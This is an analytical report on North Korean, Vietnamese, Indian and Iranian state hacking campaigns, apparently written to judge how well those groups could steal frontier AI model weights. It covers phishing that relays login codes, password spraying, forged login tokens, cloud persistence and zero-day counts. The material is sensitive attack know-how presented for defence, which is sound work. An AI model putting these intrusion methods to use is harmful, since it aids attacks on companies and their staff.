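Nobody has said publicly how much data the hackers took, and accounts of the damage conflict. According to Asia Economy's *NIS*, South Korea's National Intelligence Service told a parliamentary committee in July that the institute had been exposed for about 12 days and that "sensitive information was not leaked". The Diplomat (2021) reports that this assurance covered only the "most sensitive information", which the agency did not define. The difference could come from translation, but the second version does not rule out a serious loss. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of South Korean nuclear research center* (2021) says instead that the institute removed the malicious code before it could run.

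The case is therefore good evidence that North Korea's hackers could enter a nuclear institute's network, but almost no evidence about whether they could steal its secrets. The same is true of an attack that year on Korea Aerospace Industries, which builds the KF-21 fighter jet. Yoo reported in *Ha Tae-kyung* that the government's arms procurement agency confirmed the hack but refused to give details because the investigation was still open. An opposition lawmaker speculated that the hackers might have stolen the jet's blueprints.

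### A Russian missile maker

NPO Mashinostroyeniya, a company near Moscow, designs military spacecraft and missiles, including hypersonic cruise missiles. North Korea's hack of the company became public only by accident. GZERO Media's *North Korea hacked who now?*, citing Reuters, reports that an IT employee investigating the intrusion uploaded evidence to a service that security researchers monitor. Researchers at the security company SentinelOne found a large collection of NPO Mashinostroyeniya's internal emails and worked out what had happened.

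Hegel and Milenkoski, in *Comrades in Arms*, found traces of two North Korean groups. ScarCruft had taken over the company's email server, and a Lazarus backdoor was on Windows machines inside the network. The servers controlling the ScarCruft intrusion became active in November 2021. Staff noticed suspicious traffic in mid-May 2022, so the hackers may have been inside for about six months. Staff then asked their antivirus supplier why its product had missed the malware.

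The hackers shut down their control servers on the day the staff noticed them. Hegel and Milenkoski think this may mean the operators gave the target high priority and watched it closely. They also suggest that North Korea may have assigned two groups to the company because of its importance, though the groups might just have shared access. If North Korea did assign both groups, the case is a rare public example of it concentrating effort on one technical target, as it would have to do to steal a frontier model.

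The researchers could not confirm how the hackers got in. Reuters could not determine whether the hackers had taken any data. Control of the email server would at least have let them read engineers' correspondence, but missile designs may have been on machines they never reached.

### Attacks on defence companies in 2025 and 2026

From March 2025, Lazarus attacked three European defence companies in succession, including a maker of aircraft components and a metal engineering firm, according to SecurityWeek. The hackers offered employees attractive jobs and sent them a job description and a tampered program for reading it. The program installed a backdoor that gave the hackers full control of the computer.

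The security company ESET discovered the attacks, apparently through its own products' detections. At least one of the companies makes drones that Ukraine uses. ESET judged in *North Korean Lazarus group targets the drone sector in Europe* (2025) that the hackers probably wanted designs and manufacturing methods, partly because one of their files had "drone" in its name. That judgment is reasonable, but the hackers' motive is weak evidence of what they took. ESET did not report how long they were inside or whether they copied anything.

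Lazarus had used the same main backdoor and similar disguises for almost three years. Changing the disguise was enough to avoid detection at some companies, though researchers could still tell that Lazarus was responsible. This suggests the group did not have to invent much to get past ordinary companies' defences.

The group has since shown more skill. *Lazarus Used Post-Quantum Key Exchange to Deliver Zero-Day* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the group's malware had delivered a zero-day exploit for Windows. The hackers protected the delivery with encryption designed to resist future quantum computers. They presumably wanted to stop defenders from recovering the exploit from recorded traffic, because a zero-day loses most of its value once the software's maker learns of it.

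TechRadar's *This North Korean recruitment scam was so convincing it even fooled Google* seems to describe the same campaign. It reports that the targets included defence and aerospace companies and that the hackers' fake websites appeared at the top of search results. An AI developer's employee who opened the wrong file would normally give an attacker only that employee's permissions, but a flaw in Windows can sometimes give the attacker control of the whole machine.

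North Korea's interest extends beyond weapons. Andariel has attacked South Korean car makers and semiconductor manufacturers, according to SecurityWeek's summary of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Threats to the defense industrial base*. South Korea's intelligence service said in March 2024 that North Korean hackers had stolen product designs and photographs of facilities from two makers of chip-manufacturing equipment. The service thought North Korea might be preparing to make its own chips.

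### Vietnam's APT32

APT32, also called OceanLotus, spies on Vietnamese dissidents, neighbouring governments and foreign companies. In 2017 the security firm FireEye reported that the group had broken into a European company in 2014, when the company was about to build a factory in Vietnam. FireEye also found the group's malware in 2016 at a hotel developer that planned to expand there. The hackers usually emailed documents that ran malicious code if the recipient allowed it. Information about a foreign investor's plans would help Vietnamese officials or competitors in negotiations, but it is not a technical secret like a closely guarded design.

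The attacks on car makers came closer to technical theft. In 2019 FireEye reported that APT32 was targeting multinational car companies, and thought the aim was to support Vietnam's car industry. VinFast, the country's first major car maker, delivered its first cars that year. No public evidence shows that VinFast asked for stolen data or received any.

The best-documented case is the intrusion at BMW. The German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk reported in December 2019 that the hackers had entered BMW's network that spring and set up a fake website for its Thai branch. BMW's security team found them and watched them for months to see what they were after, then took the affected computers offline. A security expert told the broadcaster that no sensitive data had leaked and that the hackers had not reached the systems at BMW's Munich headquarters. The hackers had also targeted Hyundai.

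If that account is correct, this is one of the few public examples of a large company with a capable security team containing a mid-tier state's hackers after they had gained initial access. But the account came from an anonymous expert, and BMW did not discuss the details. Press reports also linked APT32 to breaches that Toyota disclosed in 2019, one of which may have exposed the data of 3.1 million customers. Toyota did not name an attacker, and its disclosures concerned customer records rather than engineering files.

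In December 2020 Facebook linked APT32 to CyberOne Group, an IT company in Ho Chi Minh City, and removed accounts that the hackers had used to befriend targets and send them malware. Someone running CyberOne's Facebook page told Reuters that the link was a mistake. Facebook can see who logs in to accounts and from where, so it may well have had strong evidence, but it did not publish that evidence for outsiders to check.

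APT32 kept working after Facebook exposed it. In August 2024 the security company Huntress described an intrusion at an organization that supports Vietnamese human rights defenders. The intrusion had probably lasted at least four years and resembled APT32's earlier work. The Chinese security firm ThreatBook reported soon afterwards that the group had put a tampered programming project on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to infect Chinese security researchers. Most of the cases published since 2020 concern dissidents or Chinese targets. They show that APT32 can stay hidden for years, but they provide little evidence about whether it can steal technical secrets from a large company.

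### India and Iran

In March 2013 the Norwegian telecommunications company Telenor told police that hackers had emptied several executives' computers of emails and files. The security firm Norman traced the attack to a group that seemed to operate from India and had mainly spied on targets in Pakistan. The group also attacked companies in several other industries, using only known software flaws and deceptive emails. Norman found no direct evidence that the Indian government was involved, so the case is stronger evidence of industrial theft than of a state program.

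A case involving Iran is closer to a theft of model weights because the thieves wanted a working product. US prosecutors charged two Iranians, Mohammed Saeed Ajily and Mohammed Reza Rezakhah, with hacking a Vermont engineering company in 2012 to steal software for designing projectiles, which the United States export-controls as a defence article. According to the indictment, Ajily chose which programs to steal and sold them to Iranian universities and military bodies. A third man, Nima Golestaneh, pleaded guilty to his part in the hack.

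An engineer with a copy of such software doesn't have to understand or rebuild anything from drawings. But the company was small, and such a program is far smaller than a frontier model. The case is clearer evidence that Iranian institutions were willing to pay for stolen software than that the hackers were exceptionally skilled.

### What governments leave out

The joint advisory on Andariel lists the hackers' targets by industry and type of technology, including designs for submarines and radar. It doesn't include which designs they obtained or how many attempts failed. Agencies write such advisories mainly to help defenders recognize an attack, which doesn't require a list of losses. Victims would also be less willing to report break-ins if the government then named them.

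Information about what the hackers reached is especially scarce. The FBI and CISA say Andariel seeks "sensitive and classified" information, but wherever the indictment gives the classification of data stolen from American victims, the data is unclassified. Outsiders can't tell whether the hackers failed to reach classified networks or prosecutors left out any cases where they succeeded. Prosecutors would have reason to omit such cases, because a public charge would confirm to North Korea that the files were genuine and tell other countries about the loss.

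Embarrassment also affects what organizations publish. NASA's watchdog describes its investigation of the break-in at length without mentioning that the hackers had entered its own portal, a detail that appears in the indictment. Park (2026) reported in *Personal data of 10,000 diplomats leaked in suspected cyberattack* that South Korea's foreign ministry took five months to announce that hackers had broken into its online training system. The hackers had access to the personal data of up to 10,000 diplomats and officials for nearly ten months. The ministry had not identified the attacker but did not rule out North Korea.

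Because of delays like this, the record of 2025 and 2026 is still incomplete. The omissions could make the hackers look weaker than they are, because governments hide the most damaging thefts, or stronger, because governments have little reason to publicize an attack that took nothing.

### How the victims' defences compare with an AI developer's

Most of Andariel's American victims had left known flaws unfixed on servers that anyone on the internet could reach. Installing fixes promptly, a basic security task, would have closed that route. No published account shows Andariel getting past the kind of controls on copying that SL3 requires.

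North Korea has stolen data from a network that was meant to be isolated from the internet. In 2016 hackers got into the South Korean military's internal network after compromising a server that distributed antivirus updates. A contractor had left the network connected to the internet at one data centre, and the hackers used that connection to reach classified files. Rhee Cheol-hee, a member of parliament, said a year later that they had taken 235 gigabytes, including wartime plans drawn up with the United States. The military had still not identified about 80 percent of the documents. South Korean investigators blamed North Korea, which denied it.

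This is probably the most worrying case for a developer aiming at SL4 or SL5, because RAND's higher security levels depend on isolating the weights. Somebody had already bridged the gap by mistake, so the hackers did not need an extraordinary technique to cross it. A frontier developer changes its computing clusters often and brings in many contractors to build them, which creates many chances for the same mistake. It would have to check regularly that the weights are still isolated.

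Half of a model's weights is close to useless to a thief because the model's calculation needs nearly all of them, whereas a thief interrupted after copying half of a collection of blueprints still has that half. Detecting a theft after several days could therefore save a model, but it would have been too late for many of the files Andariel stole.

Unlike missile makers, AI developers also have to let outsiders use the technology they are protecting. Hultquist (2026), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, reports a rise in attempts to train imitations of frontier models on those models' answers, though he does not attribute these attempts to North Korea. An imitation is usually weaker than the original, but making one does not require a break-in.

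Suppliers may be the weakest point that defence contractors and AI developers share. In April 2024 South Korean police said that Lazarus, Kimsuky and Andariel had broken into about ten defence contractors, some of which did not know until the police told them. In one case Andariel stole the login of an employee at a company that remotely maintained a contractor's servers. AI developers rent much of their computing power from cloud companies and depend on outside technicians to keep it running, so some of the people with access to the machines that hold model weights may not work for the developer.

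## Iran's attacks on researchers and cloud accounts

Andariel got into most of its American victims through unpatched flaws, while Iran's state hackers more often log in with a real password, which they get by deceiving its owner or by guessing. Deception and guessing could both work on an AI developer, because its researchers correspond with academics, journalists and conference organizers they have never met, and much of its work runs on rented cloud computers that staff reach over the internet.

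### Posing as journalists and security analysts

APT42 probably works for the intelligence arm of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Its hackers befriend people under false names and then send them to a fake login page. They have posed as The Washington Post and The Economist, according to Check Point's *Educated Manticore Reemerges*.

In June 2025, shortly after Israel began bombing Iran, the group approached computer science professors and security experts at leading Israeli universities, along with journalists. According to Check Point Research's *Iranian Educated Manticore Targets Leading Tech Academics* (2025), the hackers posed as employees of a cybersecurity company and wrote by email or WhatsApp, in one case asking for an urgent meeting because of the war. Their first messages never contained a link. Once a target was talking to them, they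 asked for an email address and sent what looked like a meeting link, which led to a copy of Google's login page with the address already filled in.

A second login step, such as a code sent by text message, normally stops a thief who has only the password. But APT42 used its page to collect the code too, and could then enter it on Google's real site before it expired. The page had screens for text messages, authenticator apps and approval prompts on a phone. It also sent the hackers each keystroke as it was typed, so they got part of the password even if the victim became suspicious and stopped halfway through.

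Check Point lists no screen for physical security keys, which work only on the genuine site. An AI developer that requires these keys should therefore be fairly safe from this trick on company accounts, though not on its researchers' personal accounts.

The group used more than 130 web domains. Sergey Shykevich of Check Point told The Register that the hackers used one or two for each person, which suggests dozens of targets. Check Point doesn't say how many accounts the group broke into. Some targets noticed the deception. One email gave the sender's name as "Sarah Novominski" in the text and "Sara Noviminski" in the address, and one target refused to enter a password just to join a meeting. These examples may make the hackers look clumsier than they are, because the people who noticed the trick were the most likely to report it.

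In November 2025, Israel's National Digital Agency described a slower campaign by the same group against senior defence and government officials. The hackers invited the officials to conferences or important meetings, sometimes spent weeks winning their trust, and also approached some of their relatives.

The Israeli professors resemble an AI developer's researchers more closely than Iran's usual targets do. Access to a professor's mailbox does not by itself give hackers access to a model's weights, but it lets them send messages from the professor's real account. An AI researcher would have far less reason to doubt a message from a co-author's account than one from a stranger. Iranian hackers used this method in June 2024, when they wrote to a senior official on a US presidential campaign from the hijacked email account of a former adviser.

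### From one weak password to a company's cloud

Password spraying doesn't require the hackers to talk to their targets. They try a list of common passwords on many accounts, slowly enough that the accounts don't lock, and they need only one person to have chosen a password on the list. If one employee in a thousand has done so, a company with 2,000 employees has about an 86 percent chance of having at least one such account (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰).

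Microsoft (2021) published a rare count of both attempted and successful break-ins. A group that it linked to Iran tried common passwords across many accounts, a method called password spraying, at more than 250 organizations. These were mainly American and Israeli defence technology companies, Persian Gulf ports and shipping firms. The group got into fewer than 20, or under 8 percent. It typically spread its attempts on each organization over 150 to more than 1,000 internet addresses, so blocking a few of them made little difference. Microsoft noted that multifactor login helps accounts resist password spraying.

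APT33, which Microsoft calls Peach Sandstorm, worked on a much larger scale. According to Microsoft (2023), it tried to break into thousands of organizations between February and July 2023 and was most interested in satellite and defence companies. Microsoft saw the group steal data in only a small number of intrusions, and did not say how many organizations the group broke into.

The password spraying was crude, but some of the hackers' later work was skilled. A company's cloud directory lists its accounts and what each one may control, and an ordinary account can usually read much of it. At a few victims, the hackers copied this information with free tools that security testers also use. The copied data can show an attacker which accounts to take over next.

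To keep their access, they then created a new subscription, a container for rented computers and storage, inside some victims' cloud accounts. They also installed a genuine Microsoft management program on a victim's office machine and connected the machine to their own subscription, so they could control it from there. At a handful of organizations, they set up relay machines in compromised subscriptions so their traffic came from a legitimate customer's address.

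In March 2023, APT33 stole the private signing key from one victim's login server and used it to forge login tokens. Many companies use such a server to confirm employees' identities to the cloud by signing a digital token. Someone with the key can log in as any employee without a password or multifactor login, because the cloud service relies on the login server to have done those checks. Stealing the key normally requires administrative control of the login server, which is one of a company's most sensitive, so APT33 had got well past initial access. Microsoft did not name the victim or describe its defences.

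The group later took over accounts at educational institutions, used them to sign up for new cloud accounts, and controlled further attacks from those, according to Practical 365's *Peach Sandstorm*. An AI developer watching for connections from Iran or suspicious hosting companies would see only traffic from a well-known American cloud provider, which the developer may use itself.

Multifactor login helps defend against password spraying, but Iranian hackers have found gaps in how companies use it. CISA's *Iranian Cyber Actors’ Brute Force and Credential Access Activity*, a joint advisory that American, Canadian and Australian agencies issued in October 2024, describes several. Where a login triggered an approval request on the user's phone, the hackers sent repeated requests, hoping the user would approve one by mistake. In two confirmed break-ins, a user's multifactor registration was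 still open, so the hackers registered their own device. In another, they used a public password-reset tool to reset expired passwords, then set up multifactor login on those accounts.

The advisory lists information technology among the affected sectors, but the hackers did not do much with their access. In a couple of cases they downloaded files about remote access and the organization's equipment. The agencies think the hackers sold access to criminals, and warn that the buyers may have carried out some of the recorded activity.

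At an AI developer, the same kind of directory controls who can read the storage that holds the model weights. An intruder with the powers that APT33 gained in March 2023 might be able to grant themselves access. They might also copy the weights to another account at the same cloud provider. To catch that, a limit on outgoing traffic would have to cover transfers within the cloud as well as traffic leaving the developer's offices.

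Ordinary password spraying should fail even at SL1, which includes multifactor login. For a serious developer, the greater risk is accounts that the multifactor requirement missed, such as old test accounts. In late 2023, Russian hackers used password spraying to enter a Microsoft test account that had no multifactor login, then read senior executives' email. Russia is in a higher tier, but Iran's hackers also routinely use password spraying to get in.

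### The thefts from universities and Citrix

In 2018, US prosecutors charged nine Iranians connected to the Mabna Institute, a company in Tehran. The Justice Department's *Nine Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign* explains how they deceived professors around the world. They sent emails that seemed to come from a professor at another university who had read the target's latest article and wanted to see others. The links in each email led to a copy of the target's own university login page, so the target would think he had been logged out by accident.

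The hackers targeted more than 100,000 professors' accounts and got into about 8,000. Between about 2013 and the end of 2017 they took at least 31.5 terabytes of journals, theses, books and other research. Prosecutors say they did much of this for the IRGC, but two websites also sold stolen papers and access to university libraries to customers in Iran. The often-quoted $3.4 billion is what American universities had spent on the material, not what they lost.

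The stolen data would take up at least as much space as 15 models with a trillion parameters each. But it came from more than 300 universities over nearly five years and averaged about 4 gigabytes per account. Professors download articles all the time, so few of these transfers would have looked unusual. Andariel's theft of three terabytes from one Oregon contractor much more closely resembles a theft of model weights.

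The same group also used password spraying against companies. Its 36 American corporate victims included 11 technology companies, more than from any other industry. The hackers copied employees' whole mailboxes and often set up rules that forwarded new messages to them. Prosecutors do not describe any theft of source code from these companies, but engineers' mailboxes can contain design documents and passwords.

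The Justice Department widened the case to 17 defendants in August 2026. According to Iran Watch's *17 Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign* (2026), which reproduces the announcement, three of them took part in attacks on companies and at least two government bodies, and investigating and repairing the damage cost the victims more than $20 million. No court has tested any of these allegations.

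The theft from Citrix would be stronger evidence if Iran was behind it. Citrix, which makes software for working remotely, announced in March 2019 that the FBI had warned it of a break-in. Resecurity, a small security firm, blamed an Iranian-linked group and said the thieves had taken at least six terabytes. Citrix did not confirm either claim. Its investigation found that the intruders had probably got in by password spraying, had access on and off for about five months, and had taken business documents from a shared drive. The investigation found no sign that they had tampered with Citrix's products.

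Other researchers doubted Resecurity's evidence, and the 2026 announcement does not mention Citrix. Password spraying fits Iran's habits, but so many other hackers use it that it is weak evidence of who was responsible. The case shows that the method can lead to months of access at a large technology company, but it shouldn't count as an Iranian success without better attribution.

### What happened in the 2026 war

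The United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026. In June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Peace deal unlikely to stem Iran's hackers, US officials say* that officials expected Iranian hacking to continue despite a preliminary peace deal.

Iran's hackers used password spraying to support the war. Check Point's *Iran-nexus Password Spray Campaign Targeting Cloud Environments* describes three waves in March that targeted more than 300 organizations in Israel and over 25 in the United Arab Emirates. Most were municipalities, some in cities that Iranian missiles had hit, so the hackers may have wanted to find out what the missiles had damaged. When a password worked, they logged in through a commercial VPN with an Israeli address to get around rules that block foreign logins. Check Point does not report how many organizations the hackers got into.

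Defense One's *DOJ charges 17 Iranians in cybertheft campaign* (2026) links suspected Iran-aligned groups to a disruptive attack on Stryker, a medical technology company, and to the hacking of FBI Director Kash Patel's personal email. It also mentions attacks in several US sectors on industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves. Antipov's *Хакеры кричат «мы всё уничтожили», компании отвечают «да так, у Microsoft глюк»* (2026) reports that SentinelOne researchers connected a series of the industrial attacks to Iranian state units. That summer, someone also targeted more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. CBS News' *A brief timeline of Iranian cyberattacks on U.S. companies* reported that investigators were still looking into whether Iran was responsible.

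The evidence for other attacks is mainly the hackers' own claims. Threat Beat's *With heat dome bearing down on U.S., pro-Iran hackers claim attack* (2026) reports that pro-Iran hackers took credit for a nationwide outage of an emergency alert platform in June, then said they had hit the National Weather Service's website. Hackers can easily take credit for an outage because it is publicly visible, whatever its cause. Antipov's headline contrasts hackers who say they have destroyed everything with companies that blame a Microsoft fault, and both groups have a reason to misrepresent what happened.

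Some of the hacks Iran boasts about did happen. The Justice Department seized four web domains that Iran's intelligence ministry had used to claim credit for hacks and publish the stolen data, according to MCAC's *Justice Department Disrupts Iranian Cyber Enabled Psychological Operations*. Two of the domains carried the name Handala, which the ministry presented as an independent hacking group.

| 2026 incident | Reported effect | Basis for blaming Iran |
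|---|---|---|
| Israeli and Emirati organizations | Password spraying; number breached not stated | Check Point, with moderate confidence |
| Stryker | Disruption | Suspected Iran-aligned group, in Defense One |
| Kash Patel's personal email | Break-in to a mailbox | Suspected Iran-aligned group, in Defense One |
| US industrial control systems | Attacks in several sectors | SentinelOne's research, in Antipov |
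| Minnesota water systems | More than 30 targeted | Some officials' suspicion; under investigation in August |
| Emergency alert platform | Nationwide outage | The hackers' own claim |

Stryker is the only technology company in the table, and the published account describes disruption rather than theft. None of these accounts describes Iranian hackers stealing source code or model weights from a software company or AI developer during the war. This is weak evidence that no such thefts occurred, because thefts take far longer than outages to become public. The Mabna hackers had been stealing from universities for about five years before prosecutors announced any charges.

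Destroying data and stealing it require some of the same skills. To disrupt a large company, hackers often need control of many of its machines, and once they have it, finding valuable files takes relatively little extra work. But they don't have to copy anything large, and they can stop hiding once the attack begins. The 2026 incidents are therefore better evidence that the hackers can spread through a network than that they can steal data from it.

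The people involved can also change targets quickly. In August the US Treasury sanctioned five people over breaches of critical infrastructure, and The Hacker News' *U.S. Sanctions Iran-Linked Hackers Behind Critical Infrastructure Breaches* (2026) links the hackers to the intelligence ministry. DiMolfetta's *Treasury sanctions Iranian hackers tied to critical-infrastructure breaches* (2026) reports that prosecutors had charged four of the five a week earlier in the Mabna case. If both accounts are right, people from a company that stole academic papers for the IRGC also worked on infrastructure attacks for the rival intelligence ministry, and a group's past victims are a poor guide to what it might attack next.

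### Iran compared with North Korea

Iran's hackers seem about as good as North Korea's at deceiving people, and in 2026 they showed that they are willing to disrupt American companies. Their public record against well-defended technology firms is much thinner, with nothing comparable to the Binance theft or to getting code to run inside OpenAI's build system. APT33's theft of a signing key in 2023 comes closest. Most of the Iranian campaigns described here fit within RAND's OC2 or OC3, and multifactor login with physical keys would have stopped a large share of them at the start.

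There are good reasons to think that this record understates Iran's abilities. Outsiders can see North Korea's largest thefts, but they usually can't see when Iran's hackers copy a mailbox. Those hackers have also spent much of their time on dissidents, Israeli officials and the war, so the lack of deep intrusions at technology companies may mostly reflect their orders. Microsoft found some of APT33's cloud methods in 2023 "materially more sophisticated" than its earlier ones, and the group has had three years to improve. Other evidence of Iran's abilities includes leaked internal documents from Iranian units and researchers' counts of each country's zero-day exploits.

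On the other hand, few hackers have so many capable people looking for them. Israel's security industry, Microsoft and the US government all track Iranian groups and have often been eager to publish what they find. If these groups regularly got deep into leading technology companies, at least one well-documented case would probably be public by now. Iran therefore looks somewhat less capable than North Korea of hacking an AI developer, but the gap looks smaller than the two countries' public records suggest.

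Counts of hacking also exclude secrets that employees steal. Prosecutors have charged three Silicon Valley engineers with conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies, and say that confidential data went to places including Iran, according to the Justice Department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*. The indictment, which Courthouse News (2026) published, alleges that they sent documents out through a foreign messaging app, destroyed files and gave a victim company false signed statements. The published allegations don't establish that the Iranian government directed the engineers, but if they are true, confidential material from a leading AI developer reached Iran without anyone breaking into an account.

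## How many zero-day exploits each country uses

Zero-day exploits use flaws in the victim's software and can work even against a company that installs every update on time. Analysts often compare countries by how many they use. By that count, China is far ahead, North Korea has had one strong year, and Iran doesn't appear at all. Iran's hackers mostly log in with real passwords, which doesn't require a software flaw.

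### Google's yearly counts

Google counts a flaw as a zero-day if hackers exploited it before the software's maker released a fix. Some companies use the term for any new flaw, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Tracked 75 Zero-Days in 2024* (2025), so totals from different sources may not be comparable.

A flaw enters the count only if somebody catches the attack, works out which flaw the hackers used, and shows that they used it before it was fixed. Google's analysts find some cases themselves and take others from outside reports, not all of which they can confirm. They then try to link each exploit to a group and the group to a country, using the same kinds of clues they would use for any other attack.

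The first two rows of the table come from Mandiant reports published before Google combined its own count with Mandiant's. *Zero Tolerance* (Sadowski, 2022) covers 2021, and *Move, Patch, Get Out the Way* (Sadowski and Charrier, 2023) covers 2022. *We're All in this Together* (Stone, Semrau and Sadowski, 2024) gives the first combined count, for 2023. For 2024, the table uses figures reported by The Hacker News (2025). *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) is the latest edition, and The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) adds some details.

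| Year | Total | China | Russia | North Korea | Iran | Unattributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 80 | at least 8 | 2 | at least 1 | none named | not stated |
| 2022 | 55 | 7 | 2 | 2 | none named | 39 |
| 2023 | 97 | 12 | some, number not stated | some, number not stated | none named | 39 |
| 2024 | 75 | 5 | 1 | 5 | none named | 41 |
| 2025 | 90 | at least 10 | at least 1 | 0 | none named | 48 |

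The unattributed column counts exploits that the analysts could not link even to a type of attacker, such as spies or criminals. They linked some of the other exploits to a type of attacker but not to a country. In 2024 Google attributed three zero-days to state spies without naming a state, and two more to Russian criminal groups that also spy.

Iran's hackers may have used zero-days that aren't in the table. Google attributed 15 of the 2025 zero-days to state groups in China, Russia, the United Arab Emirates "and other countries", which could include Iran. It attributed another 18 to commercial spyware vendors, so an exploit that a government bought may be counted under the vendor instead.

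### Why the yearly rankings are unstable

North Korea tied with China in 2024 and fell to zero in 2025, while China's total doubled. Chance could explain much of North Korea's swing. It averaged 2.3 zero-days a year over the three years with exact figures. If that were its true rate and each zero-day were independent of the others, about 10 percent of years would have none (e^−2.33) and about 9 percent would have five or more.

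Zero-days are not independent, which makes the swings in the counts larger. Attackers often need to chain several flaws together to take over one device, and Google counts each flaw separately. Stone and colleagues found that eight iPhone zero-days in 2023 came from only four chains. But a flaw counts once whether hackers use it against one person or tens of thousands of servers.

The 48 unattributed exploits from 2025 could also change the ranking. If North Korea was behind five of them, it matched its 2024 total. Google has also raised its overall totals as investigators have discovered older attacks, from 97 to 100 for 2023 and from 75 to 78 for 2024.

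A lower count can mean that software has improved or that hackers have become better at hiding, and CPO Magazine reports that Google saw signs of both in 2024. The best-hidden exploits are counted late or never. For example, a Chinese group called UNC3886 began exploiting a flaw in VMware, software that runs many virtual computers on one machine, by late 2021, but Google didn't count it until 2023.

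China has come first or tied for first in every row of the table, so its lead is more reliable than any single year's ranking. North Korea's count of zero for 2025 is much less informative. Its Lazarus group used a Windows zero-day in 2026, so the country had not lost the ability to use zero-days.

### Which software the exploits attack

North Korea's five zero-days in 2024 were in Chrome and Windows, while China's five were in security and network equipment, according to CyberInsider.

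Browser exploits are hard to write because a modern browser runs web pages in a sandbox, which separates their code from the rest of the computer. An attacker usually needs one flaw to run code and another to escape the sandbox. Microsoft's *North Korean threat actor Citrine Sleet exploiting Chromium zero-day* attributes one of the 2024 exploits to a group that mainly steals from cryptocurrency companies. The group combined it with a Windows flaw to escape the sandbox. Kaspersky linked another Chrome zero-day to Lazarus, which had hidden it on the website of a fake tank game.

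Flaws in network equipment are often simpler. Charrier and colleagues found that many came from basic mistakes, such as not checking user input, and gave attackers a reliable way to run commands. These flaws can still be more useful than a browser exploit because firewalls and VPN servers are always connected to the internet, so hackers can attack whenever they choose without deceiving anyone. Such devices also usually can't run the monitoring software that companies put on laptops, and one flaw is often enough to take control.

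China's hackers have exploited this kind of equipment year after year, and some know it well enough to write malware for one maker's firewalls that used the maker's undocumented file formats, according to Sadowski and Charrier. They also found at least three suspected Chinese groups using the same Microsoft zero-day in different regions in 2022, which suggests that a central supplier provides several groups with exploits. North Korean groups shared a Chrome exploit that year too, but China has far more people to draw on. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told Cybersecurity Dive that China's system for developing zero-days "includes industry, academia, and government".

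For an AI developer, the kind of software a country can exploit matters more than its total number of zero-days. North Korea's known zero-days, such as those for Chrome, are mostly useful for gaining access to an employee's laptop, which its hackers can often do with a fake job interview instead. An exploit for a firewall or for VMware may get an attacker past the barriers between that laptop and the model weights.

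The Windows zero-day of 2026 is a partial exception. Once a victim had opened a tampered program, Lazarus used the exploit to install a rootkit, malware that hides deep in the operating system. According to Mascellino, the rootkit disabled 94 of the sources that Windows uses to report activity on a computer. An AI developer that relies on intrusion-detection software on its laptops might see nothing unusual, although it could still notice strange network traffic.

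### How published flaws can replace zero-days

Once a software maker releases a fix, anyone can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, and researchers often publish a working exploit. Iran's hackers rely heavily on flaws that have already been fixed this way. Microsoft reported in 2023 that one Iranian group, which used to take weeks to adopt published exploits, began attacking a Zoho business program on the day a working exploit appeared.

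Iranian hackers also look for systems they can break into without a new exploit. The Hacker News reported in December 2026 that Iran-linked hackers were attacking industrial equipment exposed to the internet and had expanded from one manufacturer's products to several. *Iranian hackers use new modular C2 framework against Israeli organizations* (SC Media, 2026) reports that another Iranian group abused the update feature of SysAid, a program for managing a company's computers, and used one Israeli IT provider to reach another. Hackers could reach an AI developer through its suppliers in a similar way.

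North Korea also uses published flaws. In October 2026 the security company CYFIRMA said that hackers were using 21 compromised machines to probe 216 servers for PHP2Shell, a pair of new flaws in the web programming language PHP. CYFIRMA linked the hackers to Lazarus with moderate confidence. They scanned slowly and abandoned a machine as soon as anyone blocked it, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026). CYFIRMA found evidence of scanning but not of successful break-ins. Another security company, Palo Alto Networks, had blamed the same flaws for a break-in at a European government agency, but withdrew the claim.

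Attackers now exploit many published flaws before most companies have installed the fix. Mandiant estimated that the average time to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. In April 2026, attackers took only 13 hours to exploit a flaw in LMDeploy, a toolkit for running language models, according to Check Point Research's *Threat Intelligence News* (2026). They used the flaw to explore internal systems and reach the service that gives a rented cloud machine its settings and often its temporary credentials. Nobody has publicly linked the attack to a state, but AI developers are more likely than most companies to run such software. AI agents may shorten the delay further. Muncaster's *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability* (2026) reports that hackers have already used them alongside two zero-days.

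If hackers exploit a flaw after 13 hours and a developer takes three days to install the fix, the flaw works like a zero-day for about two and a half days. A state that wants one developer's weights can list the software on the company's internet-facing servers in advance and wait for a flaw in any of it. Over a year it would probably get several chances. Older flaws remain useful too, since government agencies found that attackers have the most success with flaws published within the past two years (quoted in Schneier 2024, *Most of 2023’s Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days*).

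A newly published flaw still has disadvantages for the attacker. The defender knows about it and can disconnect the affected server until it is fixed, and the attacker cannot choose when it appears. Such flaws are also most useful on systems that outsiders can reach. An intruder who needs to get through several internal barriers would have to find an unfixed flaw in each at about the same time, or wait inside the network until one appeared.

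### Whether few zero-days mean little threat

Zero-day counts don't measure the overall threat a country poses. North Korea's count for 2024 was five and Russia's was one, but few analysts would call North Korea the more dangerous of the two. Sadowski and Charrier suggest that Russia may have held back valuable exploits after invading Ukraine because it expected to lose any access quickly. The United States doesn't appear in the breakdowns for 2022 to 2025, although analysts generally rank it first. The counts therefore depend on the goals of each country's hackers and how often they were caught, as well as on their skill.

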